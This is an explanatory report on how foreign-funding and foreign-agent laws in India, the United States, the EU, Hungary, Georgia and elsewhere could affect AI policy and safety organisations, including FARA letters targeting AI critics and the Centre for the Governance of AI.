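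Research institutes have less to lose than hospitals or schools because they own less property. ICNL expects donors to shift funding from buildings towards staff and programmes, which might favour research. The bill's rules on personal liability would affect institutes more. According to PRS Legislative Research, the bill would extend liability for an organisation's offences to key functionaries unless they could show that they hadn't known about them. The maximum prison sentence would fall from five years to one.

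Opposition parties demanded the bill's withdrawal, arguing that it targeted non-profits and religious minorities. The government denied this but agreed to send the bill to a 31-member joint committee of both Houses (The Pioneer, *Explained*, 2026). The Lok Sabha referred it on 12 August. By mid-November the committee had held four sittings (Nair, *JPC likely to submit FCRA Bill report during Winter Session*, 2026). Christian groups asked the committee to have the bill withdrawn, while organisations linked to the RSS, a Hindu nationalist movement, wanted it strengthened.

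Opposition members complained that organisations had no chance to testify and that the minutes were inaccurate. The chairman, Sanjay Jaiswal of the ruling BJP, called this a "blatant lie" (Senjo, 2026, *Opposition raises transparency concerns over FCRA Bill panel*).

Parliament's winter session runs from 21 to 30 December, according to Prokerala's *Winter Session of Parliament to commence on Dec 21*, and the committee must report by the end of the first week. Christmas Day is the Friday of that week, so a report on the deadline would leave both Houses about three working days to pass the bill. On 6 December the law minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, said that the Lok Sabha would debate the bill once it came back from the committee (The New Indian Express' *Lok Sabha will debate FCRA amendment Bill after JPC report* (2026)). The government may also propose amendments, so the final text could differ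 from the March version.

### The government's defence and the Task Force's assessment

The government presents the FCRA as a "registration and disclosure regime" similar to foreign-influence laws in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. In its July factsheet, it compared registration under the Act to Britain's scheme, which doesn't require advance approval for activities. The comparison is hard to reconcile with India's own rules, which require a registered group to get the ministry's approval before using foreign money for a new purpose. In the same factsheet, the government praised the new certificates as "precise, monitorable approvals".

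The government's other arguments are better. Ministry officials can't judge foreign influence if an intermediary hides the donor, and the new form addresses that problem. It also points out that about 16,200 associations received 229.63 billion rupees in 2024–25, an average of about 14 million each. India hasn't banned foreign donations, although those figures predate the new rules and don't show which kinds of work lost funding.

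Officials have also cited the Financial Action Task Force to justify restrictions, and critics reply with its 2024 assessment, which rated India only partially compliant on non-profits. ICNL's summary of the findings explains why:

- India applied its restrictions to all foreign-funded non-profits, whatever their risk of financing terrorism.
- It penalised groups mostly for reasons unrelated to terrorist financing.
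- It classed 7,500 non-profits as high risk but couldn't show that terrorist financing, rather than general financial irregularities, was the reason.
- It introduced the 2020 amendments without adequately consulting the groups they affected.

The 2026 rules repeat much of this. They apply to every registered group, and ICNL reports that the ministry again did not consult non-profits before adopting them. India is due to report its progress to the Task Force in 2027.

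This is a strong reply to the claim that international standards require the rules. It doesn't address the sovereignty argument, because the Task Force assessed terrorist financing, not whether foreign donors should help shape Indian policy. In its July factsheet, the government relied on sovereignty and foreign influence and didn't mention the Task Force. For an AI institute, the argument about influence is the relevant one, since few people would suspect a model-testing project of financing terrorism. The ministry would need evidence that foreign grants distort Indian AI policy, and it has offered none in its defence of the rules.

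### Indian AI groups

It is unclear how much Indian AI policy and safety groups depend on foreign grants. The government's total for foreign donations covers every cause from hospitals to temples, with no separate figure for AI. The annual returns of individual groups would be the best place to look, because registered groups must list their foreign donors and the amounts received.

No effect on an AI group has been documented so far. Human Rights Watch's list of FCRA targets includes the Centre for Policy Research and Oxfam India, but no organisation that works mainly on AI. ICNL and the law firms made their predictions within weeks of the rules taking effect, and existing groups have until June 2027 to choose their purposes. Early effects might also be hard to see, because a foundation that decides not to fund an Indian institute has no reason to announce it.

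Small groups are the most likely to suffer first. To keep its registration, a group must show "reasonable activity", which the ministry now measures by whether the group has spent at least 10 lakh rupees (1 million, or roughly $10,000) of foreign money over two financial years. A student AI safety group that spent 400,000 rupees of foreign money a year would miss the threshold even if it also spent ten times as much from Indian donors.

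Read literally, the rule provides only that a group that spends 10 lakh rupees counts as active, not that a group that spends less is inactive. But the government describes the sum as a requirement for renewal, so a small group would be unwise to rely on that reading. Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas also noted that the ministry could delay or withhold a group's foreign money and later refuse to renew its registration because it hadn't spent enough.

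## How have US foreign-agent rules been turned on AI critics?

FARA, the American law that India's government cites in defence of the FCRA, requires foreign agents to register but not to get permission. Since 2024 members of Congress have asked the Justice Department to use it against critics of AI. One senator targeted a British institute that studies catastrophic risk. The requests made in 2026 mostly concerned Americans who oppose the data centres that train and run AI models. No request is known to have led to a FARA charge over AI advocacy.

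### FARA's test

A person or group has to register only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. There is a foreign principal. This can be a government or party, but also a private company, charity or individual abroad. An American citizen living overseas can count too, because the Act excludes only citizens domiciled in the United States.
2. The person is the principal's agent, representative or employee, or acts at its "order, request, or under the direction or control".
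3. The person does political work inside the United States for the principal or in its interests. Political work includes anything meant to influence officials, or any part of the public, on American policy. The Act also covers some other work, such as public relations.
4. No exemption applies.

Three exemptions matter to policy institutes. One covers academic and scientific work, but not if the institute also does political work. Another covers people who act for a private foreign principal and have registered under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, the ordinary law for Washington lobbyists. A third covers work that doesn't predominantly serve a foreign interest.

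An agent with no exemption must register within ten days and report to the Justice Department every six months, according to King & Spalding's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement in the Twenty-First Century*. The agent must also put a notice on any material it distributes for the principal and send the department a copy within 48 hours. Congress hoped a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter propagandists, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*.

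A grant alone doesn't normally make the recipient an agent, because the second condition is about instructions. The Act mentions finance only to describe go-betweens. For example, if a foreign government pays most of the costs of a foundation in Geneva, and the foundation tells an American group to campaign against a bill, the group could be the government's agent even if it has never dealt with that government.

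The word "request" makes it hard to tell who counts as a foreign agent. In a 1982 case about an Irish-American fundraising group, a federal appeals court placed a request somewhere between a command and a plea. If a funder suggests that a grantee comment on a particular bill, that may or may not count as a request.

### Ted Cruz and the Centre for the Governance of AI

On 21 November 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Britain, was doing political work in the United States and should register under FARA (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). That week the Centre and the British government's AI Safety Institute were hosting an invitation-only conference in San Francisco on safety frameworks for the most advanced models.

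Cruz had good evidence that the Centre did political work. He used its annual report to show that it had answered government requests for comment on AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and sent staff to lobby in Washington. He added that a draft federal guide to preventing the misuse of AI models cited the Centre several times. He also had evidence that the Centre was foreign, including its British registration, its mostly foreign directors and an American branch that he called a shell with a "virtual office".

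Cruz was much less clear about who was acting for whom. He called the Centre a "principal of a foreign agent", which leaves unclear whether he meant it was the agent or the principal. The law firm Wiley, in *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), took him to mean that people abroad controlled the American branch. That argument has some force because FARA covers employees, so staff of a British institute who lobby in Washington could be agents of their own employer.

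A more serious charge would be that the Centre was acting for the British government. Cruz mentioned their joint conference and research collaborations, but no instruction, contract or payment. He offered no evidence that British officials had asked the Centre to organise the conference in order to change American policy, which might count as a request under the foreign-agent rules.

Cruz also wrote that no exemption applied, but he discussed only the academic one. He was probably right that the Centre had lost that exemption by advocating policies. He didn't consider whether its staff could be exempt by registering as ordinary lobbyists, or whether their work predominantly served a foreign interest. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, was more cautious, as its title suggests.

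Cruz also misdescribed the Centre's subject in the letter. He wrote that when people call AI unsafe, they mean disinformation, bias and environmental damage, and that the Centre "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy". But he also wrote that the San Francisco conference was about "severe risks" from advanced models.

Cruz did not mention who funded the Centre. Coefficient Giving, an American funder, had made grants to it, but the American share of its budget is unclear. That share doesn't matter under FARA, because a British organisation is a foreign principal even if all its funding is American. But the American funding does complicate Cruz's account of Europeans imposing their rules on American companies. Critics in Brussels have accused groups with some of the same donors of bringing American influence to Europe.

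Cruz asked for documents by 12 December. ICNL's *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*, which tracks such letters, lists his letter but no reply from the department, though it notes an official's reply to a similar letter in 2020. President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked the Biden executive order on AI that Cruz had attacked, which removed one of his main complaints.

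### Why prosecution became more likely

FARA cases used to be rare, with only seven between 1966 and 2015. In February 2025 the new administration narrowed criminal enforcement further, but it later changed course, as Cohen, Petersen and Burbage explained in *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*. One sign of the change was the May 2026 conviction of David Rivera, a former congressman. Six years earlier, a senator had asked the Justice Department to investigate Rivera's work relating to Venezuela.

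A presidential memorandum of September 2025 told investigators led by the FBI to pursue FARA and money-laundering charges against those who support "domestic terrorism", according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026). The memorandum named non-governmental organisations, American citizens living abroad and Americans with close foreign ties as possible subjects. In *From Low Priority to High Stakes* (2025), the law firm Venable warned donors and charities that criminal enforcement was "back on the table" and noted that the Justice Department had quietly issued opinions taking an aggressive new view of an exemption that non-profits rely on.

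On 10 February 2026, the House Ways and Means Committee held a hearing on foreign influence in American non-profits. Wiley reported in *Congressional Spotlight on FARA* that witnesses wanted stronger FARA enforcement against non-profits, mainly to counter China. Caitlin Sutherland of Americans for Public Trust, a group that investigates political funding, told the committee that the Oak Foundation in Geneva had given more than $750 million to over 150 American groups in a decade.

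The day before, the committee had written to BreakThrough News, a left-wing outlet, and Tricontinental, a think tank, asking whether they were foreign agents. Both have received money from Neville Roy Singham, an American who sold his company and now lives in Shanghai. ICNL's summary of the letters describes concerns about pro-Beijing content and street protests, including protests against immigration enforcement, but doesn't mention AI.

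The FRONT Act, a 2025 bill, would go further than FARA by requiring certain tax-exempt groups to register if they took money from a "foreign country of concern", even without proof that anyone gave them instructions. Georgia's 2024 law likewise requires no such proof.

### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's three channels

AI became a central part of the dispute on 18 May 2026, when the Bitcoin Policy Institute published *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*. The think tank has an interest in the outcome because it has campaigned for two years for American leadership in computing infrastructure, which it describes as essential to national security. Sam Lyman, who wrote the report, used to run public policy at Riot Platforms, a company that the institute says works in digital assets and AI infrastructure. That is a reason to check his conclusions, but much of his evidence is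 public and can be judged on its merits.

Lyman described three channels of foreign influence.

| Alleged channel | Documented facts | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Russian state media | Chinese outlets blamed data centres for rising American electricity bills, and Russia's RT promoted campaigns to ban them | The coverage changed American opinion or policy |
| Singham's network | He funded American non-profits that share staff, offices and articles | The Chinese government directs them |
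| European billionaires' foundations | They gave money to groups that called for a moratorium on new data centres | They paid for that campaign or asked for it |

The state-media outlets did publish the articles, under their own names. Lyman's best point is that China pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centres while its outlets warn Americans about theirs. That suggests a motive, but not that the coverage changed Americans' views. He reported that support for new data centres in Virginia had fallen from 69% in 2023 to 35% in April 2026. Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, so residents had plenty of chances to form their own opinions.

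The evidence about Singham is stronger. A 2023 New York Times investigation, which Lyman cited, reported that his groups had cross-posted articles and shared one another's content hundreds of times. It also reported that they provided about a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an anti-war group that campaigns against data centres. According to Fox News, Singham gave about $278 million to six American non-profits between 2017 and 2023.

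Because Singham lives in Shanghai, he may be a foreign principal himself. If so, prosecutors wouldn't need to prove that Beijing was involved, only that he had ordered or requested political work in the United States and that no exemption applied. Funding and shared articles make such an order or request plausible but don't prove it.

The claim that Beijing is behind the network depends on weaker evidence. In a case against an Indian news outlet in the network, a Delhi Police chargesheet called the Chinese government the "ultimate paymaster". Lyman quoted the chargesheet and wrote in his conclusion that the payments in India had been "judicially identified" as coming from that government. But a chargesheet is a police accusation, not a court finding.

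Lyman also treated agreement with Beijing as a sign of influence. Tricontinental has criticised American restrictions on chip exports since 2021, as Chinese officials have. But Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip company Nvidia, also called the restrictions a failure in 2025, and he had a commercial reason to oppose them.

The figures for the European foundations are large, but most of the money has not been linked to AI. Six foreign-tied charities had given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups, according to research by Americans for Public Trust that Lyman cited. The American Energy Institute separately counted about $39 million in foreign donations to 12 groups opposing data centres. That is about 2% of the larger sum, though the two totals may cover different donors and years. It is also unclear how much of the $39 million paid for work on data centres.

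Lyman's most detailed example was a grant of $1,255,000 in 2024 from the Wyss Foundation to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform. In December 2025 Americans for Financial Reform signed a letter calling for a national moratorium on new data centres, but Lyman didn't show that the grant was for this campaign. Hansjörg Wyss is Swiss, but his foundation is an American charity, so the grant may not have come from a foreign principal. More than 230 organisations signed the letter, and Lyman cited funding from Wyss or Oak for only six of them.

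Lyman found it suspicious that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a moratorium bill before Congress 107 days after the open letter from 230 groups. But such a letter is openly coordinated, and the speed of the bill doesn't show who coordinated it or whether anyone abroad was involved. Lyman himself left open whether the three channels work together.

### How data centres and catastrophic risk became one subject

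Most opponents of data centres worry about electricity prices, water and the local power grid, while advocates focused on catastrophe worry about what a model might do, wherever it runs. Some people have both concerns, and a construction freeze would slow AI development, but evidence about one campaign doesn't necessarily apply to the other. Lyman's report doesn't mention the main funders of AI safety advocacy, including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

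Lyman nevertheless began by warning that foreign rivals shouldn't influence the discussion of AI safety, then wrote that "the same logic applies" to data centres. He linked the two mainly through a panel on "the existential threat of AI" that Sanders held at the Capitol in April 2026. Two of the four speakers, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, were Chinese. Zeng runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue is a professor who also advises China's State Council.

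Lyman called the panel the culmination of a campaign that had led to the moratorium bill. But the remarks he quoted from Xue were about the idea of an AI race and "safe zones" for cooperation on safety, and he quoted neither man on data centres. A senator could want Chinese experts in a discussion of catastrophic risk because an accident with a Chinese model could also harm Americans.

Lyman also got an important date wrong. He wrote that Xue had criticised American chip controls on Chinese television less than three months before the panel, but the date he gave for the interview, February 2025, was fourteen months before it. Xue's links to the Chinese state are still a good reason to treat his advice with caution, but they aren't evidence that Sanders or the groups supporting his bill were acting for China.

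### The letters of June and July

Lyman's report soon reached Congress. In June, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing on foreign campaigns against data centres. Days later Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department for a full investigation. Klippenstein reported in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (2026) that Singham was Cotton's main example, and that Cotton's case for investigating Americans repeated the phrase "ultimate paymaster", which came from an accusation by police in Delhi.

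On 10 June OpenAI published *PRC-Linked Influence Operations Are Targeting AI Debates in the US*. The company has its own reasons to want more data centres, but it can see some of what its users do, so its evidence could be more direct than a comparison of published opinions. Covert activity of this kind would show what people linked to China had attempted, but not that an American campaign group had taken instructions from them or that they had changed many minds.

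On 21 July, Representative Lance Gooden and five other House Republicans cited OpenAI's and Lyman's reports in a letter to the Justice Department, which Rep. Gooden's office (2026) published. They said only that foreign-linked groups "may be" shaping the debate, but asked the department to examine whether "any organizations" campaigning on AI infrastructure or chip exports should register under FARA. They began by warning of undisclosed financial ties to America's adversaries, but their concerns also included the foundations' money. The largest donors in that part of Lyman's report were from Switzerland and Britain, which are not American adversaries.

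These letters shouldn't count as separate confirmation of Lyman's findings, because the House members explicitly relied on him and Cotton used the same example and quotation. ICNL's tracker shows that such letters are a familiar tactic. Members of Congress have made similar claims about environmental groups, student organisations and pro-Palestinian campaigners since 2018. In 2020, Gooden asked whether environmental groups should register because of alleged Russian or Chinese money.

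The House members also cited a 29 June Fox News report that the Justice Department had opened a grand jury inquiry into Singham's funding of left-wing groups. A grand jury meets in secret to decide whether prosecutors have enough evidence for a charge, so an inquiry can end without one. No resulting charge appears to be public. In September, The People's Forum, a New York group Singham has funded, complained that the House had subpoenaed it, BreakThrough News and Tricontinental, but didn't mention an indictment.

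### The Justice Department's September warning

President Trump made the accusation himself on 14 September, writing that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. In another post, he grouped people who say AI will destroy the world with people who say data centres are bad for their neighbourhood, and called them all revolutionaries for an evil cause.

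Two days later the Justice Department published a press release on the penalties for unregistered foreign agents. The release also covered Section 951, a criminal law that applies to agents of foreign governments, usually in cases that resemble espionage. Klippenstein linked the warning to Trump's posts and reported that anyone furthering a foreign power's "goals" in public, even at a demonstration, would have to notify the government.

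That summary leaves out an important condition. Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* quotes the department as saying that the duties apply when a person acts "as an agent of a foreign principal or foreign government". Someone who opposes a data centre for her own reasons isn't an agent, even if the Chinese government welcomes her opposition. The department also acknowledged that the First Amendment protects free speech.

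The timing supports Klippenstein's suspicion that AI critics were among the intended audience, but he acknowledged that the warning named no particular protests. It was general enough for other groups to think it was aimed at them. In a statement reproduced in Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026), The People's Forum instead read it as a threat to people protesting against the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba.

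The law firm Wiley thought the warning might signal more enforcement, after a fairly quiet year for both laws. The summary of *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?*, a Just Security podcast by Aaron and Hickey (2026), called the announcement "unusual".

AI companies have also sought government help in other ways. Boguslaw (2026) reported in November, in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, that industry groups had spent months pressing for AI companies and federal law enforcement to exchange more information about US citizens.

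### What FARA could mean for AI safety groups

Most money for AI safety advocacy would not meet even FARA's first condition. An American group that lobbies Congress with Coefficient Giving's money has no foreign principal, however much Coefficient Giving and its American donors influence the group's work.

Jaan Tallinn is a better candidate because he is an Estonian who funds groups in the United States. If he asked a grantee to lobby for a particular bill, the grantee might have to register, but his grants alone don't show that he has made such a request. His seat on FLI's board is a closer connection, but he is one of five directors and can't direct the organisation alone.

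If Vitalik Buterin, FLI's largest donor, lives outside the United States, his 2021 gift may mean that a foreign principal has financed FLI "in major part". Under the go-between clause, a lobbyist who followed FLI's instructions could then be an agent of Buterin. But the lobbyist would also have to be working for him or in his interests, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that, because Buterin gave the money without conditions and later distanced himself from FLI's politics.

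The most exposed groups are foreign ones that lobby in Washington through their own staff, as the Centre for the Governance of AI did. They may depend on an exemption, and the Justice Department is rewriting the exemption rules. In August 2026 it said its final rule would probably widen exemptions that companies and law firms often use, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026).

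Non-profits may not get the same benefit. The Biden administration had proposed clarifying that the exemption for commercial work also covers them. Meredith McCoy, a lawyer at Venable, told Politico that she wouldn't be surprised if the new rule gave them less leeway instead (Venable, *Meredith McCoy Discusses FARA Enforcement and Nonprofit Implications with Politico*, 2026). A foreign AI company could then lobby Congress without registering under FARA more easily than a foreign charity that wanted Congress to regulate the company.

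## Which other governments label or restrict foreign-funded advocacy?

FARA can treat a private foreigner as a foreign principal. Newer schemes in the EU, Britain, Canada and Australia mostly concern people who act for a foreign government, so they would not usually cover a local AI institute because of a grant from an American foundation. Georgia and Russia have passed laws that can cover a group because it receives private foreign money, and Hungary had one until the EU's highest court ruled against it.

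There is no well-known case of any of these governments naming, registering or restricting an AI policy group under such a law, so any assessment of the groups' exposure has to rest on what the laws allow. Britain and Australia publish their registers, which researchers could check for lesser-known cases.

### The EU's proposed directive

In December 2023 the European Commission proposed a directive on lobbying for non-EU governments. If it were adopted, member states would have to write its rules into national law. Fifteen member states had some kind of lobbying register and 12 had none, according to the Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), so foreign governments could concentrate their lobbying where the rules were weakest. The Commission also noted that some member states were considering general obligations for anyone who receives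 foreign money, and it wanted a common rule before they acted separately.

A group would have to register only if it tried to influence policy on behalf of a "third country entity". EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)637*, which reproduces the articles, defines this as a government or public authority outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), or any public or private body whose actions can be attributed to one. The United States, Britain and Switzerland are third countries under this definition.

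The Commission's definition of lobbying covers most of what a think tank does to influence policy, such as meetings, position papers, draft amendments and open letters. Researchers who choose their own subject and publish their findings would be exempt, unless they were clearly trying to influence policy on behalf of a third country.

Deciding whether a private body is acting for a government would often be harder. According to the proposal's introductory notes, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2023)637*, a government may control a body through ownership or contracts, or may simply give it instructions. Officials would judge each case separately and consider how large a role the government plays in its country's economy, so a foundation in Shanghai would probably get a closer look than one in San Francisco.

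A group covered by the directive would have to register before it started lobbying and give its registration number to the officials it approached. The public would see which countries it worked for, what it wanted and roughly how much it received. The group would also have to keep its contracts and important correspondence for four years. Authorities could demand those records only if they suspected a breach or the sums were large, such as more than €1 million a year from one foreign client.

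The Commission limited fines to 1% of a non-profit's annual budget, and a warning would normally come first. An institute with a budget of €1 million would face a fine of at most €10,000.

### Whether an American foundation's grant would count

Suppose again that a foundation in California gives €300,000 to an institute in Brussels. Under the Commission's text, the institute would not have to register even if it spent the whole grant lobbying on the AI Act, because the foundation isn't a government and doesn't act for one. For the same reason, OpenAI and Google could lobby without registering. The proposal states that it imposes no duties on organisations "merely because they receive funding from abroad".

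Even money from a foreign government wouldn't always count as payment for lobbying. A €100,000 grant from Britain towards the institute's general running costs wouldn't count if Britain would have given it whether or not the institute lobbied. But the institute would have to register if Britain paid the same sum for a campaign to persuade MEPs to accept British safety tests.

Agreeing with a foreign government would not be enough to require registration either. In a November 2026 letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to back a Technology Stability Board that Canada had proposed. Under the Commission's text, this support would not make the three groups Canada's representatives. They would have to register if Canada had paid them to write the letter, but nothing suggests that it did.

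The directive would therefore help officials find out whether an advocate is working for a foreign state, but it would not address the better-supported complaint about AI safety groups, which is that a few rich donors are setting the agenda.

### Why NGOs oppose it

NGOs worried more about how national governments might use the law than about the exclusions the Commission intended. *Transparency without stigmatisation*, an article published by a network of Balkan civil society groups, acknowledged that the draft was meant to leave out research, ordinary civil society work and general foreign funding, but warned that vague definitions and unclear safeguards left room for misuse. It also warned that governments in the Western Balkans and Turkey might cite the directive as EU approval for their own "foreign agent" campaigns.

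The Commission had tried to answer this objection in advance. It wrote that its approach "differs radically" from foreign-agent laws, which it said stigmatise and intimidate organisations. It proposed neutral wording in the registers, independent supervisors and a right to go to court. It also barred member states from adding stricter rules of their own.

On 27 November 2025, Parliament adopted a position that would weaken that last protection, by 392 votes to 88 with 133 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation* (2025), MEPs would forbid member states from having weaker rules but allow stricter ones. They would also let national authorities suspend or withdraw a group's registration after serious or repeated breaches. Since a group must register before it can lobby for a foreign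 government, losing its registration could amount to a ban on that work.

The member states agreed their position on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026) reported that they too would allow additional national measures, under certain conditions, and would remove the limit on penalties. The member states added that such measures must not amount to arbitrary restrictions on particular organisations. This gives groups some protection, but they would probably have to go to court to use it. The Commission's simple ban on stricter rules was easier to apply. The NGOs' fear of misuse is better founded now than when the Commission published its draft.

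The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, supported the law's aims but considered its definition of lobbying too complex for individuals and small businesses, according to a European Parliament summary.

Parliament and the member states must now negotiate a final text. The Commission's draft gives member states 18 months to apply the directive once it is in force. If it came into force in July 2027, for example, some countries might not have working rules until January 2029.

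### The dispute over the EU's own grants

A separate dispute in Brussels concerns NGOs that receive EU money. In 2025 members of the European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament, accused the Commission of paying environmental organisations to lobby MEPs on its behalf.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, published a report on NGO funding that April. The auditors counted €7.4 billion in EU money awarded to NGOs in the main internal policy areas between 2021 and 2023, but found the published information unreliable and incomplete. They also criticised the Commission for relying on NGOs' own declarations that they respected EU values, and suggested that checking an NGO's other sources of funding could help show who was behind it.

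Parliament set up a working group to investigate. The group examined 119 contracts and flagged 63 for "reputational risk", but found no proof that the Commission had required anyone to lobby Parliament, according to Mulder (2026) in *EU Friday*, a public affairs firm's newsletter. Dirk Gotink, the EPP member who co-wrote the report, had said in February that the aim was to establish whether the funding was politically undesirable, not whether it was illegal.

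The group adopted its report by seven votes to five on 24 November 2026. According to Giufrè's *Last week, the EPP did it again* (2026), the report recommended barring NGOs from using EU money for lobbying and excluding proven offenders from EU funding for at least five years. Giufrè writes for The Good Lobby, which opposes the report. The EPP Group presented the same outcome as a defence of taxpayers in *No more parallel lobbying at taxpayers’ expense* (2026). The report won't go to a committee or plenary vote, so it isn't binding, but it is meant to influence negotiations over the next EU budget.

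None of this directly restricts a group that is privately funded. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) refuses government funding, so it would lose nothing if the EU banned lobbying with EU grants. The indirect effect could be larger, because an organisation that lost an EU grant would need another source of income. The European AI & Society Fund found in 2023 that its grantees already depended heavily on a few private foundations. A ban meant to clean up lobbying in Brussels could therefore make it more dependent on wealthy donors, many of them American.

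If the Commission adopted the auditors' suggestion, groups that combine EU grants with private donations might have to explain their private funding in more detail than the EU lobbying register requires. The change would add no new duty for groups with only private donors.

### What the EU's court decided in 2020

EU law limits how member states can regulate foreign donations. The main precedent is the Court of Justice's judgment of 18 June 2020 in *Commission v Hungary* (case C-78/18).

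Hungary's 2017 law required associations and foundations that received at least 7.2 million forints a year (then about €23,000) from abroad to register as organisations "receiving support from abroad". Donors in other EU countries counted as foreign. Registered groups had to display the description on their websites and publications, and name their larger foreign donors. Groups that refused to comply risked fines and eventually dissolution.

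The Commission sued, and the Court ruled against Hungary on two main grounds.

**Free movement of capital.** The EU treaties protect payments from the rest of the world as well as those between member states, so an American foundation's grant has some protection. The Court held that Hungary had treated organisations differently according to where their money came from, and that its registration and labelling rules were likely to discourage donors.

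The Court found that the law limited freedom of association by stigmatising associations and making it harder for them to raise money. Hungary also interfered with donors' privacy and the protection of their personal data by publishing their names and the amounts they gave.

Hungary argued that the public had a right to know who was funding influential organisations. The Court accepted that transparency could justify some restrictions, because certain groups have significant influence on public life. But Hungary's law applied to every group above the threshold, apart from a few exempt categories, regardless of its influence, so a foreign-funded amateur choir could have faced the same duties as a national campaign.

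Hungary also said it was fighting money laundering and threats to public security. The Court required evidence of a genuine and sufficiently serious threat, but Hungary had presumed that foreign money was dangerous in itself.

The judgment leaves member states considerable room to require disclosure. A country could ask everyone who lobbies on AI to name their large donors, wherever the donors live, much as Germany does in its lobbying register. A law that labelled only groups with donors in California would be much harder to defend. The government would have to show that these groups have real influence, and that their foreign donors create a problem that domestic donors do not.

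The Commission drew on this judgment when it drafted its directive. Article 1 sets the aim of avoiding "a climate of distrust" that would deter donors, and the Court had used similar language about the Hungarian law.

However, court protection is slow. The judgment came three years after the law, and Hungary did not repeal the law until 2021. It then told its State Audit Office to report on larger associations and foundations, whether their money was foreign or domestic.

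### Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office

Viktor Orbán's government soon moved to scrutinize foreign funding again, this time through a new agency. In late 2023 parliament created the Sovereignty Protection Office, which opened on 1 February 2024 with the stated task of protecting Hungary from foreign political interference.

Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office could demand information, investigate and publish its conclusions, but it could not fine anyone or close an organisation. The people it accused had no ordinary way to appeal. Its first targets in 2024 included the Hungarian branch of the anti-corruption group Transparency International and the investigative news site Átlátszó. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026), the Orbán government created the office to target independent journalists, civil society groups and academics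 who received foreign funding.

The Commission took Hungary to the Court of Justice over the office in 2024. In May 2025 a member of Orbán's party, Fidesz, introduced a bill that would have gone much further. It would have let the government list organisations on the office's recommendation, and listed groups would have needed the tax authority's permission to accept foreign support. Hungary would then have had a permission system somewhat like India's FCRA, despite the 2020 judgment. Fidesz postponed the vote that June.

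A change of government in Hungary ended the dispute before the Court did. The Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament in the April 2026 election, according to Novinky's *Magyarova vláda zruší Úřad pro ochranu suverenity* (2026). It had promised to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office. Parliament removed the office from the constitution on 15 June and voted to dissolve it on 30 June, by 135 votes to 44 with six abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026).

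The new majority declared in the abolition law that the office performed no real public function and had served "political intentions and interests". The Justice Ministry received the office's assets but not its powers. Fidesz and its ally voted against the law. Gazda (2026) reports in *Az Európai Bizottságnak bejön, hogy a Magyar-kormány kinyírta a Szuverenitásvédelmi Hivatalt* that the European Commission considered the abolition an important step towards restoring the rule of law.

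The office could have investigated an AI institute in Budapest with an American grant at any time in those two and a half years, even if the institute had broken no law, because the office investigated influence rather than offences. A public accusation alone could have led ministries to stop meeting the institute and Hungarian partners to stop working with it.

### Money or direction

The laws differ most in what a government must show before it can demand registration. Georgia can rely on a group's financial accounts alone under its 2024 law, while Britain must show that a foreign power directed the work.

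| Law | Trigger | Duty | Maximum or main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive, as the Commission proposed it | Lobbying on behalf of a government outside the European Economic Area | Register, keep records, give officials the registration number | Fine of 1% of annual budget for non-profits |
| Georgia, 2024 law | More than 20% of annual income from abroad | Register as pursuing the interests of a foreign power and publish finances | Initial fine of 25,000 lari (about $9,000), with further fines for continued refusal |
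| Georgia, 2025 foreign-agents law | Political or similar work as the agent of a foreign principal | Register and report activities and finances | Five years in prison |
| Russia, 2022 law | Foreign support or other "foreign influence", with political or other listed activity | Label publications, file reports and accept bans on some work | Fines, and two years in prison for most repeat offences |
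| Britain, scheme in force since 2025 | Political influence work at the direction of a foreign power | Register within 28 days | Two years in prison, or five under the stricter tier |
| Australia, 2018 law | Political influence work on behalf of a foreign government or political organisation, or a related body or person | Register within 14 days | Five years in prison |
| Canada, 2024 law | An arrangement with a foreign state or state-linked body to influence politics or government | Register within 14 days | C$5 million and five years in prison |

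### Georgia and Russia

Georgia's 2024 law is the clearest example of one triggered by foreign funding alone. Many well-known Georgian organisations refused to register as pursuing a foreign power's interests because they considered that description false.

The government then passed two stricter laws in April 2025. It modelled one closely on FARA, with prison as a possible penalty, and argued that Georgia was only doing what the United States does. But a similar text can have very different effects in Georgia, where groups lack the decades of court decisions and official guidance on who counts as an agent that Americans charged under FARA can rely on. They must instead trust a government that has already accused organisations like them of serving foreign powers.

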